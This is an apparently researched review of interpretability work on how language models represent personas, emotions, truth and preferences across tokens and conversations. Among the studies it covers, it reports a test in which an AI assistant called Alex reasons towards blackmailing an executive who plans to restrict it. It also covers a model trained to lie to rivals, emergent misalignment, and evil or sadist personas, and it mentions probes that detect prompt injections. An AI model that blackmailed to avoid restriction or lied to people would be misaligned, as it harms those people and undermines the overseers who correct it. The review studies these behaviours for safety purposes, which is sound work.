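Conversation history can affect behaviour even when the latest messages are identical. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) examines how models position themselves towards a user, for instance by fostering dependence. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two different histories left the models about 60 points apart even though both conversations then continued with the same neutral messages. The gap remained after the prompt that had established the relationship was removed, and the order of the earlier turns made no difference. This effect may not apply to personas, since the paper concludes that instructions and personas decay while these accumulated states persist. The paper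 also leaves open whether the models reread the history or retrieved a stored result.

### What averaging hides

An average over a reply can change even when the persona doesn't. Suppose a model's projection onto the assistant direction is always 8 on code tokens and 4 on prose tokens. A reply that is half code averages 6, and one that is a quarter code averages 5. If the user starts asking for more explanation, the average falls as if the model were moving away from the assistant persona. An average can also hide a real change, since a brief lapse into another character may barely affect the mean of several hundred tokens.

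An instruction's influence varies a lot within a reply. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, generated replies with a prompt that asked for a trait such as sycophancy. They ran each reply through the model with and without that prompt and subtracted the activations token by token. At layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, the sycophancy prompt changed the activations a lot at some reply tokens and hardly at all at others. They saw similar patterns for other traits and models.

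The reply's words were the same in both runs, so the differences must have come through attention, either to the instruction or to earlier tokens whose activations the instruction had already changed. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the size of the whole difference, not the projection onto a persona vector. But the projection onto a unit vector can't change by more than the activation does, so the instruction can't have raised the projection onto any sycophancy direction by much at tokens where it barely changed the activation.

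This is fairly direct evidence that an instruction does not add a constant amount of a trait to every token. The projection itself could still be steady, because the comparison measures only what the instruction adds to the effect of the reply's words. Both runs contained the same sycophantic reply, and its words might have kept the projection high even without the instruction.

Heyman and Vandeputte also found that they could estimate how strongly to steer each token from its activation. Their models, which use these estimates to steer some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks. A token's activation therefore seems to contain information about how strongly the trait should be expressed there. That would make sense if the model uses the persona where it is relevant to the next words.

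### Taking the vector from other positions

Researchers can build a direction from activations averaged over the reply, averaged over the prompt, or taken only at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. Wu and Henriksson computed all three versions for seven traits but ran their experiments only with the reply average, so their results don't show which is best.

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors while varying the text that the model read and the tokens from which they took the activations. They tested 20 targets in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Seven of the targets were personas or styles, such as happy, angry and flattering, and the others included mentioning coffee, refusing to answer and talking nonsense. The researchers steered only while the model was generating, and counted a reply as a success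 if it showed the target and was still readable. The first column of success rates covers all targets, models and methods of building a vector. The second covers only personas and styles in Gemma 2 9B, with vectors built by subtracting means, as in the persona vector recipe.

| Text the model read | Activations from | All targets | Personas in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | last token | 0.48 | 0.93 |
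| Prompt only | mean of all tokens | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Prompt and answer | last token | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Prompt and answer | mean of all tokens | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Answer only | last token | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Answer only | mean of all tokens | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Over all targets, the last token of the prompt worked best and the average over the answer alone worked worst, even though the behaviour appears in the answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that good steering vectors come from positions where the model is about to produce a behaviour rather than positions where the behaviour is visible in the text. They selected the best layer and strength for each option, which inflates the scores, but the last prompt token also beat the answer average when they made those choices on separate questions.

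For personas in Gemma, averaging over the prompt and answer did about as well as using the last prompt token. Position still mattered, because the last token of a finished answer scored only 0.69 even though the model had read the prompt. The low score for answers alone doesn't necessarily apply to persona vectors, since these are usually computed by having the model read both the prompt and the answer, then averaging over the answer only. None of the six options does exactly this, which may help explain why, as Ye and colleagues note, Anthropic reached a different conclusion about sources for a small set of persona traits.

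Their explanation for why averages work is that a style has to continue throughout a reply. An angry reply has to stay angry, so at many of its tokens the model is also about to write something angry. By contrast, the task of giving the antonym of "big" is over once the model has written "small". Consistent with this explanation, in 16 tasks like this one, averages over text that already contained the answer steered much less well than activations from just before the answer.

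Ye and colleagues also removed from the averaged vectors their component along a direction taken from the token just before the behaviour. For averages over prompt and answer, the success rate across all targets fell from 0.52 to 0.31 in Gemma and from 0.53 to 0.33 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Much of what makes the whole-text average effective is therefore also present in the activation at a single well-chosen token. This is consistent with a persona signal that recurs wherever the model has to keep up the character, but equally consistent with a constant signal.

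## Measurements at single tokens

Projections onto a direction computed from averaged activations can vary widely across the tokens that were averaged. In their study of emotion directions, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt a particular emotion, and averaged the activations over each story. When they measured individual tokens, the projections were higher in passages that expressed the emotion or gave grounds for inferring it than in the rest of the story.

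This is the most detailed work on single-token readings along directions of this kind, but it is about emotions, which probably change faster than personas. Its results mainly show which patterns are possible for personas and how to test for them carefully.

### Emotions token by token

There were 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed from the emotion vectors the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral transcripts. This reduced some of the fluctuation between tokens, although the main findings held without it. Some of the fluctuation in a raw projection is therefore unrelated to emotion, and projections onto persona vectors probably also fluctuate for reasons unrelated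 to the persona.

They then measured the directions in transcripts from more than 6,000 evaluation scenarios, mostly at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In one transcript, a user is excited to be talking to an AI. The happy direction is strongly active in the message and the reply. The calm direction is close to inactive during the user's exclamations and becomes active at the colon before the reply. In another transcript, a user asks about a contract but has forgotten to attach it. The surprised direction stays low during the request, then spikes in the model's reasoning at phrases such as "I don't see".

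The longest example comes from a test of an earlier version of the model, in which an AI assistant called Alex learns that an executive is about to restrict it and is having an affair. Activation along the desperate direction stays near its baseline during the opening emails and rises sharply when the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair private. It is high again while Alex reasons towards blackmail, and drops when Alex answers a friendly email from the chief executive. The first peak reflects the executive's desperation and the later ones reflect Alex's, so an average over the whole transcript would combine the two.

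Sofroniew and colleagues picked such examples from the fifty transcripts with the highest average for each direction. The examples show that large swings happen within a conversation, but not how common they are.

### The last token before the reply

In the format they used, the last token before the model's reply is the colon in "Assistant:". This token is the same in every conversation, so any difference between readings there must come from the context.

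To separate the user's emotion from the model's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages whose tone differed from that of a sensible reply. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Each message ended with "What do you think?", and they compared the readings at the full stop before this question with those at the Assistant colon. The two were barely correlated (r = 0.11). In all eight cases, the loving direction was more active at the colon than at the full stop.

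They then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the readings over those tokens. The readings at the colon predicted this average better (r = 0.87) than the readings at the user's full stop did (r = 0.59). Much of the reply's emotional tone was therefore present in the activations before the model began writing.

With only eight prompts, these correlations presumably pool readings for many emotions, which makes the 0.87 harder to interpret. If readings were high for the loving direction and low for the desperate direction at every token of every reply, whatever the user had written, readings at the colon would predict those in the reply very well without carrying any information about the user's message. This would be a confound in a study of emotions, but it is the more interesting possibility for personas, because an emotional profile that the assistant brings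 to every reply is close to what people mean by a character.

The three correlations are also barely consistent with one another. If they all came from the same set of readings, correlations of 0.11 and 0.87 would limit the third to about 0.586. A value of 0.59 would then be possible only because of rounding, and only if the reply's readings were almost exactly a weighted sum of the readings at the full stop and the colon. The researchers probably computed the 0.11 from a different selection of emotions, so comparing 0.87 with 0.59 is safer than comparing either with 0.11.

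Readings at the colon also correlated with behaviour much later in the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the blackmail test and ran each one fifty times. Versions with a higher desperate reading at the colon tended to produce more blackmail. But the text up to the colon is the same in all fifty runs of a version, so the reading is too. It therefore cannot explain why the model resorted to blackmail in some runs and not in others, which must depend on something that happened after the colon.

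### How earlier words affect later readings

A stricter test of persistence keeps the words at the measured tokens fixed and changes only what came before. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model two versions of a message about a ten-year marriage, one saying things had been really "hard" lately and the other saying they had been really "good". Both continued with the same sentence about a big anniversary party with close friends and live music, and then asked what to do.

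The researchers subtracted the happy readings in one version from those in the other. At "hard" or "good", the difference was largest in the early layers. During the sentence about the party, it was very small in the early layers. In the late layers, it peaked at "throwing", the second word of that sentence, and continued at a low level through the rest of the shared text. It was large again at the colon after "Assistant".

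Since only one word differed, any difference at later tokens must have arrived through attention. The signal faded without disappearing, then grew stronger again where the model was about to respond. If a persona signal behaved the same way, a measurement in the middle of a user's message would make the persona look almost gone shortly before it returned. This is only one pair of messages, though, and the model's earlier interpretation of the marriage was also relevant to the party, so such a difference might fade further during a message on an unrelated subject.

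Another pair of messages differed only in whether the user, who felt great, had taken 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large amounts. The early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed. In the late layers, the terrified direction became more active in the 8,000-milligram version as the message went on, with the sharpest difference at the start of the reply. Since the user was cheerful in both versions, this difference reflected an assessment of the situation rather than the user's mood. A measurement on the user's tokens can therefore combine information about the user with preparation for the reply.

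A model's representation of a person's emotion can also return after a gap in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which two people felt different emotions, followed by a statement that mentioned both people again. At a word such as "her", the reading for that person's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later layers, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low.

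The model therefore tracked who felt what without keeping both emotions active at every token. A persona could work similarly, but this result fits both retrieval and re-derivation. The late layers at "her" might have retrieved an emotion already assigned to her, or they might have gone back to the word "calm" earlier in the context and worked out again whom it described.

### Present speaker and other speaker

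Emotion readings on the user's tokens mostly describe the user, and readings on the assistant's tokens mostly describe the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues checked whether the model uses different directions for the two. They generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant with a randomly chosen emotion for each, and computed four kinds of direction:

| | From the human's tokens | From the assistant's tokens |
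|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | present speaker | other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | other speaker | present speaker |

The two present-speaker directions for an emotion were very similar, and so were the two other-speaker directions, but the present-speaker directions were nearly orthogonal to the other-speaker ones. The model seems to have one direction for "the person speaking now is angry" and another for "the person they are talking to is angry". The original vectors from the stories were more similar to the present-speaker directions.

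Neither kind of representation was specific to the assistant. The researchers got very similar directions when they replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, and when they presented the whole dialogue as a story told by the assistant. For emotions at least, the model seems to use the same representation for whoever is speaking.

The standard methods for measuring personas average activations over the assistant's own reply, so if personas work like emotions, persona vectors and the Assistant Axis would describe whoever is speaking. A researcher who projects activations from the user's tokens onto them would mostly be measuring the user. The assistant's persona might still be represented at those tokens, but along a nearly orthogonal direction that the projection would miss. A drop in the projection during the user's message could therefore mean that the assistant's persona is absent,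 or that the model represents it differently while someone else is speaking.

### The search for an always-on emotional state

The readings so far concern emotions relevant to the current words. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for an emotional counterpart to a steady persona. They wanted a probe that would work even when the speaker was hiding the emotion or talking about something else.

They generated dialogues under five conditions. In each, an opening passage described how a character felt, and the conditions varied in how that feeling related to what the character then said. The researchers pooled the dialogues and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to identify which of 15 emotions the speaker had from activations during the speaker's turns. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.067. On the tenth of the data that they had held out, the accuracies were:

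| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Emotion expressed naturally | 0.713 |
| Emotion hidden | 0.760 |
| Emotion not expressed, neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Emotion not expressed, writing a story | 0.760 |
| Emotion not expressed, discussing other people | 0.826 |

The neutral topic is probably the best test because the speaker's words should contain the fewest clues there. Accuracy was much lower on this topic but still nearly six times chance. From these numbers alone, one might conclude that the model represents a constant emotional state.

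Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents. The passages where it was most active had little recognisable emotional content, and the readings were very weak overall. They suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues, which the held-out dialogues would have shared.

A probe for unexpressed feelings should be active in some passages where nobody expresses any, so the lack of visible emotion is not decisive by itself. The weak readings are more damaging, because a state present at every token should produce clear readings wherever a character has strong feelings. It may also be that ordinary documents seldom set up a hidden emotion as explicitly as the opening passages did, in which case the probe may have had little to detect. The test was still useful. A probe for a constant persona that had passed only on held-out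 role-play dialogues would be open to the same doubt.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest two ways their search could have missed a constant emotional state. One is that the model may represent it nonlinearly. Suppose that anger corresponds to activations of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and calm to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The activations for each emotion average to (0, 0), so the difference between the averages is zero, and no single direction separates the two emotions. But a model could tell them apart by checking whether the two entries have the same sign.

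The other possibility is retrieval, in which the state exists only implicitly in the keys and values of earlier tokens and attention can recall it when needed. Since keys and values are computed from the residual stream, the emotion must then have been present in some form at some earlier tokens, but not necessarily at all of them. The researchers offer retrieval as an interpretation of a negative result and did not test it by changing the cache.

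### The Assistant Axis during the user's turn

Beckmann and Butlin measured a persona direction during user turns. They used a conversation that Lu and colleagues constructed, in which a user gradually leads Qwen 3 32B to talk as if it were conscious. In one condition they did not steer the model. In the other they capped its projection onto the Assistant Axis at the assistant's tokens but not at the user's.

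Without capping, the readings on the assistant's tokens drifted away from the assistant end of the axis, while with capping they stayed near it. On the user's tokens, the readings were nearly identical in both conditions throughout the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the model uses the axis to represent the user during user turns, and that its own persona is active along the axis only while it is writing.

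How much this shows depends on which layers they capped, which layer they read, and whether the model wrote new replies under capping. Beckmann and Butlin don't state the layers, and they leave further details of the experiment to an online repository. The possibilities differ in what could have affected the readings at the user's tokens:

| | Model writes new replies | Original replies reused |
|---|---|---|
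| Reading at or below the first capped layer | changed words | nothing |
| Reading above the first capped layer | changed words and stored activations | stored activations |

Lu and colleagues' best setting for this model caps layers 46 to 53, and they took their readings at the middle layer, 32. If Beckmann and Butlin did the same, the caps could change the readings only by changing the text, because layer 32 comes before every capped layer. The stored activations therefore could not have affected the readings at the user's tokens, and finding no effect from them would be uninformative. The readings at the assistant's tokens did change, so under these settings the model must have written new replies.

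The result would have been guaranteed if Beckmann and Butlin's first experiment had capped layers 32 to 47, the layers changed in their later cache-editing experiment, while reading layer 32 and reusing the original replies. Capping would have moved the assistant readings directly, and nothing could have moved the user readings. This setup seems unlikely, because they describe capping the model's own generation so that it responds as the helpful assistant, which suggests new replies, and they describe the user readings as "nearly identical" rather than the same.

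Most likely, the user's messages stayed the same, the replies changed from those of a conscious-sounding character to those of an assistant, and the readings at the user's tokens hardly changed. This is evidence against a persona that keeps the same position on the Assistant Axis at every token. If the model inferred its persona again at every token, including the user's, the change in the replies should have changed those readings.

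The evidence comes from a single conversation in which the user's messages were all about the model's consciousness. These messages may have affected the projection so strongly that they hid a smaller effect of the replies. The model may also represent its own persona along some other direction while the user is speaking, a possibility suggested by the nearly orthogonal emotion directions. Projecting the user's tokens onto persona directions for both the present speaker and the other speaker would help distinguish these explanations.

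The experiment provides little evidence about steadiness within a reply. Beckmann and Butlin's argument that a persona is a region rather than a point relies on fluctuation from token to token, but the plot they cite shows one reading per reply, averaged over all its tokens at layer 32. The fluctuation probably exists, since emotion readings clearly vary within replies and a persona instruction affects some reply tokens far more than others. But the plot doesn't show its size or timing, which would matter for their argument.

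### Signals that fade slowly

Some signals in language models last for many tokens. Researchers have studied these with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features, or directions, from a large dictionary. An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each token's activation separately, and many of its features correspond to particular words or bits of grammar.

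Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long the projection onto a feature's direction stays high after the feature has been active. They define its persistence after τ tokens as

R(τ) = (later − baseline) / (peak − baseline)

where the baseline is the average projection over all tokens, the peak is the average over tokens where the feature is active, and the later value is the average τ tokens after those. Suppose the baseline is 1, the peak is 5 and the later value is 3. Then R = (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, so half of the increase remains. A value of 1 means that all of it remains, and a value of 0 means that the projection has returned to its baseline.

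The later value is an average over many occurrences, so an R of 0.5 could mean that the signal fades to half its strength every time (a projection of 3), or that it stays at full strength half the time (a projection of 5) and vanishes the other half (a projection of 1). The two cases would suggest very different mechanisms.

Luo and colleagues measured persistence in two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. As a control, they joined sentences from different sources into shuffled documents, which kept each sentence intact but removed any connection between sentences. Persistence declined more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. In natural documents, earlier feature activations also helped to reconstruct later ones, though less at longer distances. This benefit disappeared when the earlier activations came from shuffled text.

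The control shows that some of the persistence comes from the continuity of the document, not just from the structure of individual sentences. It doesn't show that the model carries anything forward, because a document about whales keeps mentioning whales, and each mention could activate the same feature again. The test with the hard and good marriages is better evidence on this point because the words at the measured tokens were the same.

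To find out how long each feature lasts, Luo and colleagues trained a new kind of sparse autoencoder in which every feature has a running state:

state now = λ × previous state + (1 − λ) × current activation

Each feature has its own λ, learned during training, between 0 and 0.999. If a feature has an activation of 10 at one token and 0 afterwards, its state with λ = 0.1 is 9, then 0.9, then 0.09. With λ = 0.9 it is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. Training favours a high λ when carrying the state forward helps reconstruct later activations.

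Most features were fast, and a small minority were slow. Features with a higher λ also had a higher R in the model's own activations, so the learned timescales reflect something about the model. Fast features were easier to explain from the surrounding text and were active relatively often at nouns. Slow features were active relatively often at punctuation and conjunctions, and tended to reflect broad subjects. The researchers also joined exam questions from different fields into one text. A linear probe that used only the slowest features identified the current subject almost as well as one whose features they had chosen using the subject labels.

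A persona, like the subject of a text, applies to long stretches and affects many different words, so it is reasonable to expect persona directions to change more slowly across tokens than most features. Slow features also tend to activate on punctuation, which suggests that the choice of token matters. Measuring only at content words could miss tokens where the model gathers information about the wider context.

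Luo and colleagues also tested whether slow features retain information about a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They trained a probe at the end of the untrusted material and applied it without retraining up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary sparse autoencoders detected injections best at the start, but their performance fell towards chance with distance, while slow features kept a clearer signal.

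Part of this comes from the method itself, because the autoencoder keeps a running state that the language model does not have. With λ at its maximum of 0.999, about 70% of a feature's state would remain after 350 tokens even if no trace of the injection were left in the model's activations. Luo and colleagues think that both the stored state and renewed activity of the same features contribute. Only the renewed activity would be relevant to whether a model keeps its persona active, so R, which they compute directly from the model's activations, is the safer measure.

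An earlier method, from *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025), has a similar problem because it selects for smoothness, so its results don't show how smooth the model's representations are to begin with. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues set aside a fifth of the features in advance as high-level ones and trained them to be similar at neighbouring tokens. On a text made up of a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita, the high-level features changed smoothly and mostly at the boundaries, whereas the features of a comparable ordinary autoencoder varied at almost every token. This shows that information about the wider passage is available at individual tokens. When Luo and colleagues measured R for a temporal autoencoder, its high-level and low-level features did not clearly differ in persistence.

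### Measuring the persistence of a persona

Luo and colleagues tested their method on subjects and prompt injections, not on persona directions. Applying R to a persona would not require a sparse autoencoder, since R needs only the projection onto a direction and a rule for when that projection counts as high.

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* uses the standard deviation across tokens for persona vectors. R would add information about the order of the readings, which the standard deviation ignores. Suppose one model's readings alternate between 1 and 9, while another's stay at 1 for ten tokens, then at 9 for ten tokens, and so on. Both sets of readings have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. In the first model, a 1 follows every 9, so R after one token is (1 − 5) / (9 − 5) = −1. In the second, another 9 follows nine out of ten 9s, so the average reading after a 9 is 8.2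 and R is (8.2 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0.8.

The baseline would have to come from many conversations with different personas. If a model played the ghost throughout a conversation with a projection of 9 at every token, a baseline computed from that conversation alone would equal the peak, and R would be zero divided by zero. With a baseline of 5 from a wider set of conversations, R would be 1 at every distance, as it should be for a steady signal.

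R could also be high because a model playing a ghost keeps using ghostly words. To rule this out, researchers could run a finished conversation with and without the system prompt that sets up the persona, as Heyman and Vandeputte did with single replies, and subtract the projections onto the persona direction. The difference would show how much of the reading comes from the instruction, directly or through stored activations, and how quickly that part fades. If researchers kept measuring through the next user message to the following Assistant colon, they could also see whether the persona signal drops during the user's message and then returns, as the happy reading did in the message about the anniversary party.

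## Whether a direction keeps its meaning during a conversation

A steady projection onto a direction is evidence of a steady persona only if the direction keeps the same meaning throughout the conversation. Suppose the projection stays at 9 for fifteen turns, but a high value goes with a helpful assistant at turn one and with a fraud imitating a helpful assistant at turn fifteen. The persona would then have changed without any change in the projection. Researchers usually establish a direction's meaning on short, ordinary prompts and assume that it stays the same late in a long conversation. Most tests of this assumption use directions for truth or preference while changing the persona, so their results apply to persona directions only by analogy.

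### When true and false answers trade places

The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found for factuality is the best-known case. They wrote yes/no questions about basic science and about the model itself, balanced so that "yes" was not the true answer more often than "no". They then pasted each possible answer into Gemma 3 27B's reply and recorded the activation at the "Yes" or "No" token. A logistic regression on these activations gave a direction that separates true answers from false ones. An answer's score φ is its projection onto this direction, apart from a rescaling and a constant. For a set of questions, the margin is

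margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

Here are invented scores for two of their questions, on the assumption that the true answer to both is "No":

| Question | Answer | Before the conversation | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can sound travel through the vacuum of space? | No | 3 | 3 |
| | Yes | −3 | −3 |
| Do you experience qualia (subjective experiences)? | No | 2 | −2 |
| | Yes | −2 | 2 |

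The margin for the first question is 6 both times, while the margin for the second goes from 4 to −4. Pooling the questions gives 10 and then 2, which would hide the reversal because both totals are positive. The average of the four scores is 0 both times, so tracking only the average projection would show no change. The margin can also miss a change, since lowering all four scores by 2 would leave it the same. Something like this happened in one of the real conversations, where answers of both kinds moved towards the false side.

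Before turning to realistic conversations, Lampinen and colleagues tried a script in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. Gemma's accuracy on general questions then fell from 99% to 12%. Scores on the factuality direction also reversed, as did scores on an ethics direction fitted in the same way. The researchers suspected that these directions tracked which answer the situation called for rather than which was true. For the later experiments, they therefore fitted the factuality direction on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, always labelling the true answer as true.

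The direction still reversed on questions about the topic of a conversation. One conversation was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The accuracy of Gemma's answers also fell from 78% to zero on questions about chakras, but was still 95% on general questions. The general questions also kept a positive margin, partly because the researchers chose a layer where the direction worked on such questions in these same conversations. The pattern was similar across the later layers, so the choice of layer probably matters little. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one.

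Both conversations were existing scripts that the researchers replayed through Gemma. The result was similar when they repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies. Text that the model didn't write is therefore enough to set up the change. This is only weak evidence for the text route, because a replay also fills the key-value cache, and the activations at the answer token could depend on a role that the model computed many tokens earlier.

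### Which role the model is playing

The sign of the margin can change quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one insisting that they are conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy Gemma was playing. Both sides of the argument were in the context by then, so the margin can't simply reflect how much had been said about consciousness. Earlier turns still affect it, though. When the researchers extended the chakra conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its own replies, the margin moved much of the way back but stayed below zero.

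Stories had far less effect than the conversations. After Gemma had supposedly written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story barely changed. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma. The stories also involved fewer exchanges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fictional frame.

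Other evidence suggests that models represent a character they narrate differently from one they speak as. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 3 4B across three settings: the default assistant, role-play (for example, as a janitor or a dog) and storytelling. Role-play shared many features with the default assistant. At the middle and later layers they studied, features that bring out assistant-like behaviour were active in role-play, though less than by default, and absent in stories. There were only five such features at one layer and two at the other, and this size of Gemma barely showed the reversal Lampinen and colleagues found, so the connection between the two results is weak.

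Lampinen and colleagues also steered Gemma with a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say yes to questions about chakras when there was no earlier conversation, but more likely to say no after the chakra conversation. Steering had a similar effect before and after the consciousness conversation. Whether steering keeps its effect seems to depend on the conversation, and a direction that passes one check late in a long conversation may fail another.

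### What the direction stood for in the first place

A probe's reading can reverse because the direction never meant what the researchers thought, rather than because its meaning changed. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this can happen in a game where a model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted on those trials could be tracking either.

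Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. Each probe's score is how often it ranked a randomly chosen 1 above a randomly chosen 0, where guessing gives 0.5. At the last layer, a probe fitted only on trials with allies scored 0.006 on trials with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with about twice as many examples, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still contained the true bit, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had hidden it.

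Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples are a remedy of the same kind, but they separate only two of the three things that the direction might track. Take a question about chakras whose true answer is "No":

| Situation | True answer | Answer called for | Answer the character believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Believer in chakras | No | Yes | Yes |

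The first two rows resemble the examples used to fit the direction. In these rows, the true answer can differ from the one called for, but it always matches what the character believes, because someone playing opposite day still knows the truth. The true answer and the character's belief differ only in the third row, where the direction reversed. The direction may therefore have represented "true according to the current character" throughout. Lampinen and colleagues lean towards a similar view, attributing the changes to role-playing rather than to changed beliefs. One could test this by fitting a direction on several sincerely mistaken characters, with labels for what is actually true, and checking whether it still reverses for a new mistaken character.

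### Preferences that follow the persona

The evidence for this kind of character-relative meaning is more direct for preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B repeatedly choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000. From these choices they computed a utility for each task, which is higher the more the model favours it. They fitted a linear probe to predict the utilities from the default assistant's activations at the end of the task message. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

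They then gave Gemma a prompt describing Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, and pasted in replies that carried out 500 harmful requests and 500 matching harmless ones. Under the default assistant, the harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher. The replies were the same in both cases, so the change must have come from the persona prompt through attention. The difference did not reverse for a probe on embeddings from a separate text model, which should mainly capture what the conversation is about. It also did not reverse for Gemma's own probe under a prompt for a more benign character, so a persona prompt alone isn't enough. The reversal occurred only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the probe at the end of the reply. The difference shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of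 the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

When Gilg and colleagues applied the probe to activations recorded under the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with that persona's utilities. This is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variance, but it has the right sign. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so the probe should have predicted them badly if it had only learned what the assistant likes. The researchers also trained a probe on each of seven personas and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest, although its predictions leaned towards the persona it was trained on.

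In a stronger result, Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the assistant's preference direction at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. This raised the chance that Gemma would choose a given task from about 5% to 95% on average across six personas. When they steered during open-ended writing, the evil persona became more evil, but the default assistant did not become measurably evil. Both results fit the description that the direction represents what the current character favours, though testing it only on the assistant might suggest that it has nothing to do with cruelty.

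Two perpendicular directions can give the same readings if the entries of the activations vary together. For example, if both entries of a two-dimensional activation are always equal, as in (2, 2) and (5, 5), then projecting onto (1, 0) gives the same reading as projecting onto (0, 1). So although the directions fitted for different personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, this does not necessarily mean that they differ in meaning. Similar readings are better evidence of shared meaning than a high cosine similarity is.

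When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 122B into a sadist, however, probes hardly transferred between the assistant and the sadist, with correlations of −0.10 and +0.05. Fine-tuning alone can't explain this, because the assistant's probe carried over to eleven fine-tuned characters in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering also failed to produce a comparable effect in Qwen. An ICML abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* calls the representation "largely shared across personas", but the revised paper concludes only that "some preference information transfers", which fits the results better.

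### Does role-play change what the model treats as true?

Gilg and colleagues' direction also separated true statements from false ones under the default assistant persona. In Gemma, a prompt to be a compulsive liar reversed the order of true and false statements along the direction. Because the direction tracks preference, the reversal may show only that the liar persona prefers falsehoods. The model would still have to represent what is true to lie reliably.

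Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for that representation in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. They used 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, and two kinds of false statement. Some were errors the persona would have accepted, like the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. The others covered similar topics, but the persona would have known they were false. They scored each statement with a truth probe, scaled so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They also made the model assert the persona's errors, challenged it, and counted how often it stood by them.

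The Llama experiments compared three kinds of training. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on answers in character. The second, Open Character Training, also trains a written description of the character's worldview into the model. The third produces emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious much more broadly.

| Training | Rise in the truth score of relevant falsehoods | Stood by them when challenged |
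|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

The truth scores in the last row come from different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so they are not exactly comparable with the scores for the historical personas. Still, a model fine-tuned to answer as Darwin claimed to be Darwin almost every time, and its truth scores for Darwin's errors hardly rose.

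Prompting without training also had a limited effect. At one layer, a persona prompt lowered the raw scores of all kinds of statement, by 1.61 for truths the persona knew, 1.88 for falsehoods the persona would have rejected and 0.91 for the persona's own errors. The distance between known truths and the persona's errors therefore shrank by 0.70. The scores moved the way they did in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, but the persona's errors did not move into the range of true statements. Some of this effect doesn't depend on the particular persona. When Sturgeon and colleagues used biographical questions and answers instead of a prompt, the persona's errors in Llama gained 0.88 relative to the other falsehoods. The gain was 0.67 with facts from other people's biographies and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts.

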